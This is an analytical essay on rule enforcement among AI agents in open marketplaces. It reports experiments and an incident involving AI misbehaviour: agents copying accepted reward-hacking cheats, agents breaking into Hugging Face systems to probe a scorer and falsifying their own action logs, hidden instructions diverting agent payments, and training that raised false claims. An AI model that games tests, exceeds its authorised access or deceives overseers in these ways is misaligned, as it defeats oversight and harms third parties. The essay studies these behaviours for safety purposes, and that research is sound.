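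This worked because a handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and each browser automatically checks a site's certificate before showing the page. The evidence is also unusually good because public logs record almost every certificate, so an outsider can find a faulty one and prove the fault.

Symantec still got more time because it was so large that a sudden ban would have broken much of the secure web. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, within days in 2011, and it was bankrupt within a month. DigiNotar's failure was more urgent, though, because hackers had issued themselves certificates that somebody then used to spy on people in Iran.

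The certificate rule that browsers enforce well is narrow. A fraudster who controls a web address can get a valid certificate for free. Browser makers run separate systems that warn users about fraudulent sites, but these can only flag sites they have already found.

### Protecting users or stopping a service

A block protects the people who impose it, but it stops a service only if the service depends on them. A certificate authority depends on browsers because its certificates are worthless if browsers don't accept them. A harasser needs the victim to receive the message, so the victim's server can end that harassment by refusing it. But people who trade abuse images need only one another. Other servers can keep the images away from their own users and disks, but this doesn't help the abused child.

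Services in an open marketplace differ in the same way. If firm B sold invented solvency reports and most buyers' agents refused to hire it, B would run out of customers unless it came back under a new name. A service that writes phishing emails has customers who know what they are buying, and its victims can't refuse the sale because they aren't part of it. Even if every respectable firm blocked the service, leakage might hardly fall. To reduce it, somebody would have to cut off something the supplier can't easily replace. Hosting may not qualify, since McColo's customers were able to replace theirs.

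AI services are also harder to police than social networks, even when buyers object. The moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed assessed an unfamiliar server by reading its rules and public posts, but a firm buying an AI service can't read the provider's dealings with other customers. Those customers may not know they have anything to report, whereas the target of an insult usually does.

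Speed also matters more with agents. If Bluesky removes a post after 8.5 hours, it still protects everyone who would have seen it later. B delivers its report in a minute, and by the time anyone objects, the shop owner may have cancelled her order with the parts supplier. Other agents move money or delete files. Blocking an agent afterward would prevent it from doing this again but wouldn't undo the first act, because the damage is outside the network.

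For fast, private calls, the browser is a better model than the Mastodon server because it checks a site before loading it. The makers of the most popular agents could agree to refuse unapproved services, and could publish every approval so that outsiders could look for mistakes. This would work best for rules that can be checked as exactly as control of a web address, such as rules about who operates a service.

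## Whether AI agents can enforce rules on one another

Browsers can refuse a bad certificate because a few companies decide which issuers to trust. In an open marketplace without such companies, each agent would have to judge its own trading partners and refuse to deal with the bad ones. Economists worked out decades ago the conditions under which this can keep strangers honest, and in 2026 researchers began to study it with AI agents. In one set of simulations, a burdensome rule lasted longer when agents refused to deal with rule-breakers, but never permanently. Other evidence from the same year shows agents copying their peers' misconduct instead of punishing it.

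### What later partners need to know

If firm B cheats the bicycle-shop owner and never deals with her again, she can't punish it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that other people can punish the firm for her. B may stay honest with a customer it will never meet again if it would lose the cooperation of later customers by cheating her.

How enforcement works depends on what players know. In one of Kandori's results, they know only their own experience. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe the method, which economists call contagion. A player who meets a cheat responds by cheating every later partner. Those partners do the same, so a single offence eventually ruins the market for everyone, including the offender. This deters cheating only because players foresee the collapse.

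Kandori's other, more hopeful result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each player carries a label that changes systematically as the player behaves well or badly. The label could be, for example, a reputation, a membership or a licence.

An open marketplace needs labels more than a village does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* notes that exclusion is powerful in small groups, where members can observe one another accurately, while large groups with less information have to rely on contagion. Labels also have to be hard to manipulate. Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) analyses a market in which players choose which evidence of their past conduct to disclose, and proves that sufficiently long-lived players will almost never cooperate. A research service that shows buyers its best reviews and hides the rest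 is in a similar position. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) summarises other work in which the outcome depends on how much a record retains and how it changes.

### The farming game

Kandori's players are self-interested and behave well because they fear the consequences of misbehaving. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies agents that follow their principles regardless of the consequences. Punishment can't deter such an agent, but it can stop the agent from growing, so that its principles die out.

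Chassang, an economist at Princeton, models this as a farming game. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and beer requires both. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm. The two can see each other's principles, and both must agree to trade or neither gets any beer. Each farm then divides its beer between humans, who drink it, and investment in expansion. Some farms die each round. New farms replace them, and most of these inherit the principles of the farms that invested most.

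Giving beer to humans slows a farm's growth because the farm can't invest what it gives away. A farm that gives away half its beer will win new farms at half the rate of a selfish farm that trades just as often. If all the generous farms trade with anyone, one selfish farm can multiply until it has almost replaced them. Giving away beer can stand for following any rule that slows a supplier's growth and benefits someone outside the deal. Firm B would face the same pressure if it paid for licensed filings while a rival used stolen ones.

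### Why a chain of checks unravels

If generous farms refuse to trade with selfish ones, a lone selfish farm has no partners and soon disappears, but this protection can erode. A farm that gives beer to humans and trades with anybody goes unpunished, because nobody checks whom it trades with. It grows as fast as the farms that refuse selfish partners, and faster if there are any selfish farms to trade with. Such farms can therefore accumulate, and once there are enough of them, selfish farms have partners again.

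The generous farms could also refuse to trade with any farm that trades with selfish ones. But nobody would check whether farms follow this new rule, so they could drop it without penalty. Chassang proves that this happens however many levels of rules are added, because nobody enforces the top rule, and once farms drop it, nobody enforces the one below. A population of purely selfish farms, by contrast, is stable.

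Under a recursive rule, each farm refuses any partner whose principles are weaker than its own, and this rule is itself one of the principles. A farm that drops any principle, including the requirement to check others, loses all its partners at once.

Let s be the share of beer that these enforcers give away, and suppose that a fraction ε of farms deviate from the package. An enforcer finds an acceptable partner with probability 1 − ε and invests 1 − s of the beer, so on average it invests (1 − s)(1 − ε). Deviants can trade only with one another and invest at most ε. The enforcers therefore grow faster as long as

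ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If they give away half their beer, they can repel any invasion of less than a third of the population.

The recursive clause will protect a bad rule just as well as a good one. Suppose farms keep all their beer and refuse anyone who differs from them in any way. By the same calculation, they can repel invasions of up to half the population, because they give nothing away.

### Small invasions and large ones

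A population that repels small invasions can still fall to a run of bad luck. To study this, Chassang considers N farms of two types, recursive enforcers and selfish farms. One farm at a time dies and is replaced, and very occasionally a farm switches type, with equal probability in either direction. As switches become rarer, the long-run average share of enforcers approaches

(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹).

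With s = 0.5 and N = 10, (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ is 0.5⁹, or 1/512. The share is then 1/513, about 0.2%, so over a long enough period the population is almost always selfish.

The reason is that selfish farms need only a third of the population to gain the advantage, while enforcers need two-thirds. One selfish farm among nine enforcers takes over about once in 38 attempts, while one enforcer among nine selfish farms takes over once in 19,683.

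The formula gives even smaller shares for larger populations, but these long-run shares also take very long to emerge. With 100 farms, a single selfish newcomer takes over about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so if newcomers were rare, the enforcers could last beyond any period of practical interest. They have less protection in an open marketplace, where many new suppliers can arrive at once. Chassang also considers equal switching rates optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover a lost one.

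### Enforcing only from strength

Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcement as a solution. Pragmatic farms give beer to humans and refuse to trade with outsiders only while they form a large enough majority. When they are in the minority, they trade with everyone and keep their beer, which lets them survive until conditions improve.

The table compares the average amount each farm invests under the two strategies when the full gift is half the beer and each trade yields one unit. It uses thresholds from one of Chassang's calculations, in which pragmatic farms refuse outsiders once they make up 50% of the population, begin giving at 85% and give the full half at 95%.

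| Selfish share of population | Unconditional enforcer | Its selfish rival | Pragmatic enforcer | Its selfish rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Unconditional enforcers fall behind once selfish farms exceed a third of the population, but pragmatic enforcers never do. Chassang proves that if the thresholds are suitable and switches are rare, every farm is pragmatic and gives the full amount at least half the time.

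This is a far better result than 1/513, but in the table humans receive only a quarter of the pragmatic farms' beer in the first row and nothing in the other three. Suspending a rule whenever too many others break it may be reasonable when the rule requires a contribution to the common good. It would be a terrible way to enforce a ban on malware, because the ban would lapse just when malware was most common. Pragmatic agents also need to know how common the good types are, so anyone who could falsify that figure could switch off enforcement.

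### What happened in the simulations

Chassang then replaced the equations with AI agents. Each of 100 farms had a constitution (a short list of written principles), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read before deciding what to plant, whether to trade and how much to give away. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in every round, and Chassang ran it ten times for each of four starting constitutions. All four required farms to return at least half their beer to humans, although the pragmatic version lowered the minimum to 30% when the trading partner had not committed to sharing.

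| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse those who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse those who don't enforce (the recursive rule) | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version of the recursive rule | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

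Enforcement clearly helped humans, who received 44% more beer when farms refused partners that didn't share. The recursive rule raised the percentage shared further but gave humans hardly any more beer, because farms turned down so many partners that production fell by 17%. Pragmatic farms lost about as much trade as the recursive enforcers but delivered a quarter more beer, though this difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

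Sharing declined over time under every constitution. By rounds 80 to 100, the first three groups gave humans only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic group shared more throughout, but its sharing also declined. The farms' principles about humans gradually weakened, gained conditions or were replaced by notes on growth and seed yields, though few farms became openly selfish. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, so enforcement was still preventing some trade after most of its benefit had disappeared.

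Some of this decline comes from the simulation's design. After every round, each farm revised its own constitution, which had room for only ten principles and was also its only memory. Each farm also had a 25% chance per round of having one principle rewritten from scratch. Chassang chose high rates of death and change to make the simulations cheaper. A company could remove this source of drift by keeping its agent's rules in a file that the agent can't edit, but that wouldn't stop the company itself from weakening the rules, or a rival from starting with weaker ones.

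The four constitutions also differ in how often they mention humans. The pragmatic version mentions them in three principles and the simplest in one, so some of the improvement may come from repetition, which makes a commitment harder to lose. A run that gave farms the sharing rule three times, with no trade restrictions, would help separate the effect of repetition from that of the restrictions.

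The main ranking held with other models. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. Chassang also tested GPT-5-mini once with each of two methods for choosing which principle to rewrite. The pragmatic constitution came first both times, but with one method the recursive rule did worse than the simpler rule of refusing to trade with selfish farms.

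### Who can read the rules, and who needs a partner

Chassang's agents can discipline one another only because they can see one another's principles. The paper is inconsistent about what they saw in the main simulations. According to the main text, they read the partner's constitution, but an appendix describes a summary of whether the partner shares, how much, and whether it is selective about its partners. If they saw the summary, someone else had already done the hardest part of checking the partner.

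Firm A's agent has only B's Agent Card, and B could advertise an admirable constitution there while running its service on different instructions. Chassang raises a similar problem with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Outsiders can read it, but they can't easily check that Claude applies it at every key decision.

Alternatively, agents could respond to what others have done rather than what they profess. That requires records of past conduct, and suppliers will prefer to disclose the flattering ones, which is the problem Pei identified.

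The other crucial assumption is that nobody can make beer alone, because a farm that grew both crops could ignore every boycott. Chassang accepts that agents can't discipline one another in this way if production becomes concentrated and integrated. A supplier that did its own research, held its own data and sold directly to users would lose little if other agents boycotted it.

Chassang treats concentration among model developers as a separate issue, because many independent agents can run on a few models and still refuse to do business with one another. That is true, but agents built on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses. If one can be persuaded to abandon a rule, the rest probably can be too, and a boycott needs at least one agent that still follows the rule.

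### When agents copy the cheat

In the farming game, an agent that sees a partner's bad principles can refuse to trade. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what agents do when they see a teammate cheat and get away with it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had been accepted. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

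| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
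| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

In the last two rows, a warning worked well before the system had approved the cheat and poorly afterwards. In another experiment, where the cheat was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. The first is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often cited acceptance as their reason for copying. The second is that the record shows a method that works, which is tempting when every honest attempt has failed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible, which would explain why rejection reduced copying but did not stop it.

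This contagion is almost the reverse of the one economists had in mind, in which players spread bad behaviour as a punishment and the prospect of it keeps everyone honest. Vaid's agents spread bad behaviour because cheating seemed normal or useful, so the spread deterred nobody.

It also creates a dilemma for any shared record of misconduct. Later partners can't punish a cheat they haven't heard about, but hearing about it may teach them how to cheat. A market could perhaps publish the verdict on a supplier and withhold the method of cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading, but hasn't done so yet.

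In a larger experiment, Vaid placed one agent that persistently cheated in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

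Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A buyer can't assume that every Claude model will do the same, because Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

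### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents followed one another into real misconduct during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The problems were difficult, some of them impossible, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. But many communicated through an improvised message board, and hundreds went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

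Most of the agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had found the answers to their tasks by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify answers obtained that way. The scorer did not check for this, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in did not improve their scores.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also had reasons other than peer pressure. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their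 peers. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully.

Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others hesitated and then gave in. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Neither report gives the number of agents that refused on principle, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

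The agents enforced some rules on one another. They adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Agents also pressed one another to keep promises, including promises to sacrifice their own tasks for experiments that might help the group.

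Agents can create and enforce norms without anyone in charge, although these agents sometimes ignored requests to wait, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Most of the norms served the group's project, but such enforcement, like the recursive clause in the farming game, can support a bad aim as easily as a good one.

The refusals didn't stop the attack because the attackers didn't need the agents that refused. A selfish farm gets no beer without partners, but hundreds of agents were still willing to share discoveries and divide up the work. Like defederation, walking away kept the refusers out of the attack but didn't stop the others. The attack subsided after many agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

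In the same incident, some agents developed ways to falsify the logs of their own actions to try to deceive the scorer. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were all small tests, but a reputation system that relied on agents' own logs would be vulnerable to the same trick.

The 90% figure is not a forecast for commercial agents. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they ran without many of the safeguards on its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tasks were also not typical. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. METR also had to rely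 on an AI model to read most of the material, and warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### Telling someone who can act

Agents that can't stop misconduct by refusing to take part might still report it. Chassang recommends training agents to recognise bad behaviour in others, preserve the evidence and explain it to humans or other agents, since no central monitor can watch every exchange. There is also a theoretical case for leaving punishment to specialists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when specialised enforcers are effective enough, cooperation is best sustained if they alone punish each offence, once. Ordinary members can then keep cooperating with one another, whereas under contagion they have to stop.

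In the Hugging Face incident, no agent told a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, much as the coding agents on the sepsis project each left safety problems for the others to handle. Others saw no way to reach anyone, and a few posted warnings on the message board, where most readers were also taking part in the attack.

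Some of this should be fairly easy to improve. Whoever runs an agent can tell it where and when to send reports. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Vaid's results suggest that agents should also report early, before a cheat has won approval.

Even a prompt report helps only if the person who receives it understands it and can shut something down. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed.

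## Whether competition favours aligned services

Refusing or reporting a bad service takes effort. Competition could save some of that effort, because customers tend to leave a service that treats them badly for one that treats them well. A proof shows that this can work even when every supplier is biased, but it requires customers who can tell good services from bad, and it guarantees nothing for third parties.

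### How rival biases can cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do as well with several biased AI services as with one perfectly aligned service. In one version of the paper's game, each provider commits to a way of answering questions, as a company does when it releases a model. The user works out which service would help her most, consults only that one, and acts on what she learns. Each provider cares what she does, whether or not she used its service.

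Let u be the user's benefit and U₁ to Uₖ the benefits to the k providers. The theorem requires weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

whatever she does and whatever the facts are. In other words, some weighted mix of the providers' aims must match hers to within ε. If a perfectly aligned service would give her V, she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own service. Nobody has to know the weights.

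Suppose the bicycle-shop owner is choosing between two brands of brakes, Red and Blue, and each is equally likely to be better. Each maker runs an AI adviser. The owner gains 0.6 from the better brand and 0.4 from the worse one. Each maker shares her preference for good brakes, but also gains 0.3 if she buys its brand and loses 0.3 if she buys the other.

| What happens | Owner | Red's maker | Blue's maker | Average of the makers |
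|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is better, she buys Red | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red is better, she buys Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Blue is better, she buys Red | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blue is better, she buys Blue | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each maker always wants to sell its own brand, but the average of their benefits equals the owner's in every row, so ε is zero. Suppose Red's adviser always recommends Red, and the owner follows it because she has no better information. She averages 0.5, Red's maker 0.8 and Blue's maker 0.2. If Blue's adviser starts telling the truth, she switches to it and averages 0.6. Blue's maker also rises to 0.6, because she buys Blue whenever Blue is better. Red's adviser can win her back only by being equally accurate.

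The general proof uses the same idea. If the user were getting less than V − 2ε, any provider could win her by behaving like a perfectly aligned service. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so each must benefit at least as much now as it would if she were served perfectly. The same is then true of the weighted mix of their benefits. Since that mix is within ε of her own benefit in both cases, she can't be more than 2ε worse off now than if she were served perfectly, which contradicts the assumption.

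Suppose both advisers favour Red. Honest advice would lower each one's average from 0.8 to 0.6, so neither offers it, and the owner stays at 0.5. Every mix of their aims still contains the extra 0.3 for Red and the loss of 0.3 for Blue, and the constant c can't remove this difference because it shifts both brands equally. The smallest possible ε is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees her only 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. More advisers with the same bias wouldn't help. Advisers could easily share a bias, since every adviser that earns a commission gains more if she buys new brakes than if she repairs the old ones.

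Collina and colleagues tested how closely mixes of models can match a person's views. They gave one model 100 differently worded instructions and had each version judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. Measured against the judgments that the original instructions produced, the best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single version. For film ratings by real people, mixing reduced the error by more than 70%. Mixes of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did. The condition is therefore easier to meet than alignment of a single model, but the remaining error is still large. Rewording an instruction also doesn't imitate a commercial bias that every supplier shares.

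### Many users and everyone else

The theorem covers one user, or many who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who disagree. If providers can treat each user differently, a similar condition protects every user separately, and a new user with unusual aims can't undermine the others' protection. But a provider that must offer everyone the same service may withhold useful information from all of them to stop a few from acting on it. In one of the paper's examples, no user learns anything useful in equilibrium. A stronger condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee, but it fits survey data less well, with errors about 40% larger.

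This is encouraging for contested values. If services can adapt to their users, a parent who objects to adult content and a customer who wants it could each find one that suits them. It is harder to suit both with an open-weight model that everyone downloads in the same form.

Neither theorem protects outsiders. If a customer wants a fake nude of a classmate, competition between image services will get him a more convincing one. The classmate isn't choosing a service, so her interests count only if the customer or a provider shares them. In the farming game, too, generosity to outsiders put farms at a disadvantage, and they could sustain that generosity only by enforcing it.

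The theorems also assume that each user knows how well every service would serve her and uses the best one perfectly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are highly stylised and that even the equilibria are hard to compute.

### When buyers can't tell good services from bad

Suppose a safe research service costs 10 to provide and is worth 14 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 4 and is worth 5. If buyers can't tell them apart and half are unsafe, the average service is worth (14 + 5)/2 = 9.5, so buyers pay at most 9.5. Safe suppliers can't cover their costs and leave. Once buyers notice that only unsafe services remain, they pay at most 5. Trade in a safe service would have created a gain of 4, compared with 1 for an unsafe one, so most of the possible gains from trade are lost. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof described it in 1970 using the example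 of used cars, where bad cars ("lemons") drive out good ones.

The outcome depends on the share of services that are safe. If that share is s, the average service is worth 5 + 9s, which reaches 10, a safe supplier's cost, when s is 5/9 (about 56%). A market with 60% safe services could survive at a price of 10.4. But at that price a safe supplier earns 0.4 on each sale and an unsafe one earns 6.4, so unsafe suppliers have far more reason to join. In an open marketplace nobody can keep them out, and as they join, the safe share can fall below 56%.

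*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that registries of agents and tools have this problem. An Agent Card or a tool description explains how to call a service, but has no standard field for how often the service's answers are right. Errors compound when services call one another: if three services in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that safe suppliers are leaving real registries for this reason.

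### What a certificate changes

If a trusted certifier identifies the safe services, those services can again sell for up to 14 and the rest for up to 5. A false certificate is then worth up to 9 to an unsafe supplier, so getting one has to cost more than 9 to deter cheating.

Suppose each supplier makes one sale at a price of 14, and each application for a certificate costs 2. A safe supplier that spends 10 to provide the service and always passes the test earns 14 − 10 − 2 = 2. An unsafe supplier can gain up to 9 from a false certificate. If it passed one time in ten, it would spend 20 on average before succeeding, so it wouldn't apply. If it passed one time in three, it would spend only 6 on average, and many unsafe suppliers would apply. The test can therefore deter unsafe suppliers even if it occasionally passes one. But a supplier with a thousand customers would gain up to 9,000 from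 a false certificate, so the certifier has to make the test much harder to cheat or keep repeating it.

The certifier may also be dishonest. Mittal wants certifiers to publish their tests so that others can rerun them, and perhaps to put up deposits. Like suppliers' deposits, these measures work better for exact tasks than for solvency reports. A supplier and a certifier could also still profit from colluding until buyers noticed.

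Good information doesn't guarantee good choices either. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make judgments, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and let them delegate each one to an AI system from a pool of ten. When people saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they got better at avoiding bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in their number. When people saw both measures, they avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of judgments, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

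A certificate is even less effective when the harm falls on people outside the sale. Suppose two services produce reports worth 14 to the buyer. One licenses its data and costs 10 to run. The other uses stolen data and costs 4, while the data's owner loses 8. A perfectly accurate certificate would help a buyer who objects to theft, but a buyer who cares only about price could use it to find the cheaper service. The certificate protects the owner only if enough buyers care about the theft, or if someone else, such as a court or a payment company, acts on it.

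### AI agents as buyers

AI agents might be better buyers than people because they can question hundreds of suppliers without getting tired. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses to order Mexican food or hire contractors. Each customer's agent had to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value to the customer.

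When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Both did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

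The agents also tended to accept the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues found that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than that of any other factor they measured. A supplier that takes an extra minute to check its work would lose most sales in such a market, and better service or a lower price would hardly help.

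Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for dishonest sellers' fake credentials, invented reviews or hidden instructions, but GPT-4o and two small open models often did. Hidden instructions sometimes diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest seller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all the proprietary models in this study, so the percentages are out of date. The newer models may compare offers more patiently, but the test would have to be run again to find out.

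### AI agents as sellers

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, looked for ways that markets run by AI agents break down. In a simulation called The Crash, five firms sold the same product for a year to 50 customers, each of whom bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When customers compared three firms and Gemini 3 Flash ran the sellers, the firms undercut one another until 13 of 15 across three runs were bankrupt, and the average price ended at 3.4 times cost. Ten of 15 went bankrupt with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where prices settled at about twice cost. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

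Instructing firms to hold their prices above cost helped when each customer saw only one firm. When customers could compare all five, the price war worsened and more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all five had the instruction.

The second simulation, The Lemon Market, had 12 sellers of used cars, some of them false identities run by one fraudster who could replace an identity once its ratings fell. With three false sellers, the fraudster took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, the share was 10% to 17%, which is low for someone who controlled three-quarters of the sellers. But buyers became wary and made about six bids per round instead of ten, which also hurt honest sellers. Telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality cut the fraudster's share by about 30% when half the sellers were false.

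Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on both markets. Its "economic alignment" score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, the highest of 20 models; Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. In The Crash, the survival rate of untrained competitors rose from zero to 68% when trained firms were present. Fraud detection rose only from 88% to 92%.

The result shows that developers can train market behaviour directly, and that a larger model won't necessarily have it. The score itself is more debatable. It averages stability, resistance to fraud, the survival of firms and profit. The trained firms learned to hold prices near twice their cost, which is good for sellers and better for customers than a monopoly price of 3.4 times cost. But a customer might reasonably prefer a market in which prices could fall further without bankrupting the firms.

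### Training to win an audience

Developers can also train models to win customers, which may make them less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. One method, used for the results below, also trained them on the audience's reasons. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

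| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen on social media and amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception. In sales, Qwen became slightly more misleading but gained almost nothing, which suggests that some of the change came from the training itself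 rather than from any advantage in lying.

AI models served as the audience and judged truthfulness, although real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). All the models in the study are old and weak by current standards, but sellers still have the same incentive, because they keep the extra sales while the public bears most of the losses from false claims unless a court holds the seller liable.

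Economic pressure can change an agent's choices even without training. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose memes to post in a simulated market for attention. When the instructions made an agent's survival depend on its earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. Yet returns fell for six of the ten models.

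In tournaments, the more ethical agents earned more overall. But agents kept choosing harmful memes after the simulated platform had removed one of theirs, so they learned little within a run from either the penalty or the better returns from behaving well. Over a longer period, owners might replace the agents that lose money. That would favour ethical agents only where harmful behaviour earns less, and in these tournaments the researchers set how much each kind of meme earned.

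### Changing what the market rewards

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that alignment in a market depends partly on the market's rules. Learning agents will pick up whatever behaviour the rules reward, so a rule that rewards manipulation can undo careful training. Older evidence that rules matter a great deal comes from Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, who found in 1993 that simulated traders that bid at random, but couldn't trade at a loss, captured nearly all the available gains.

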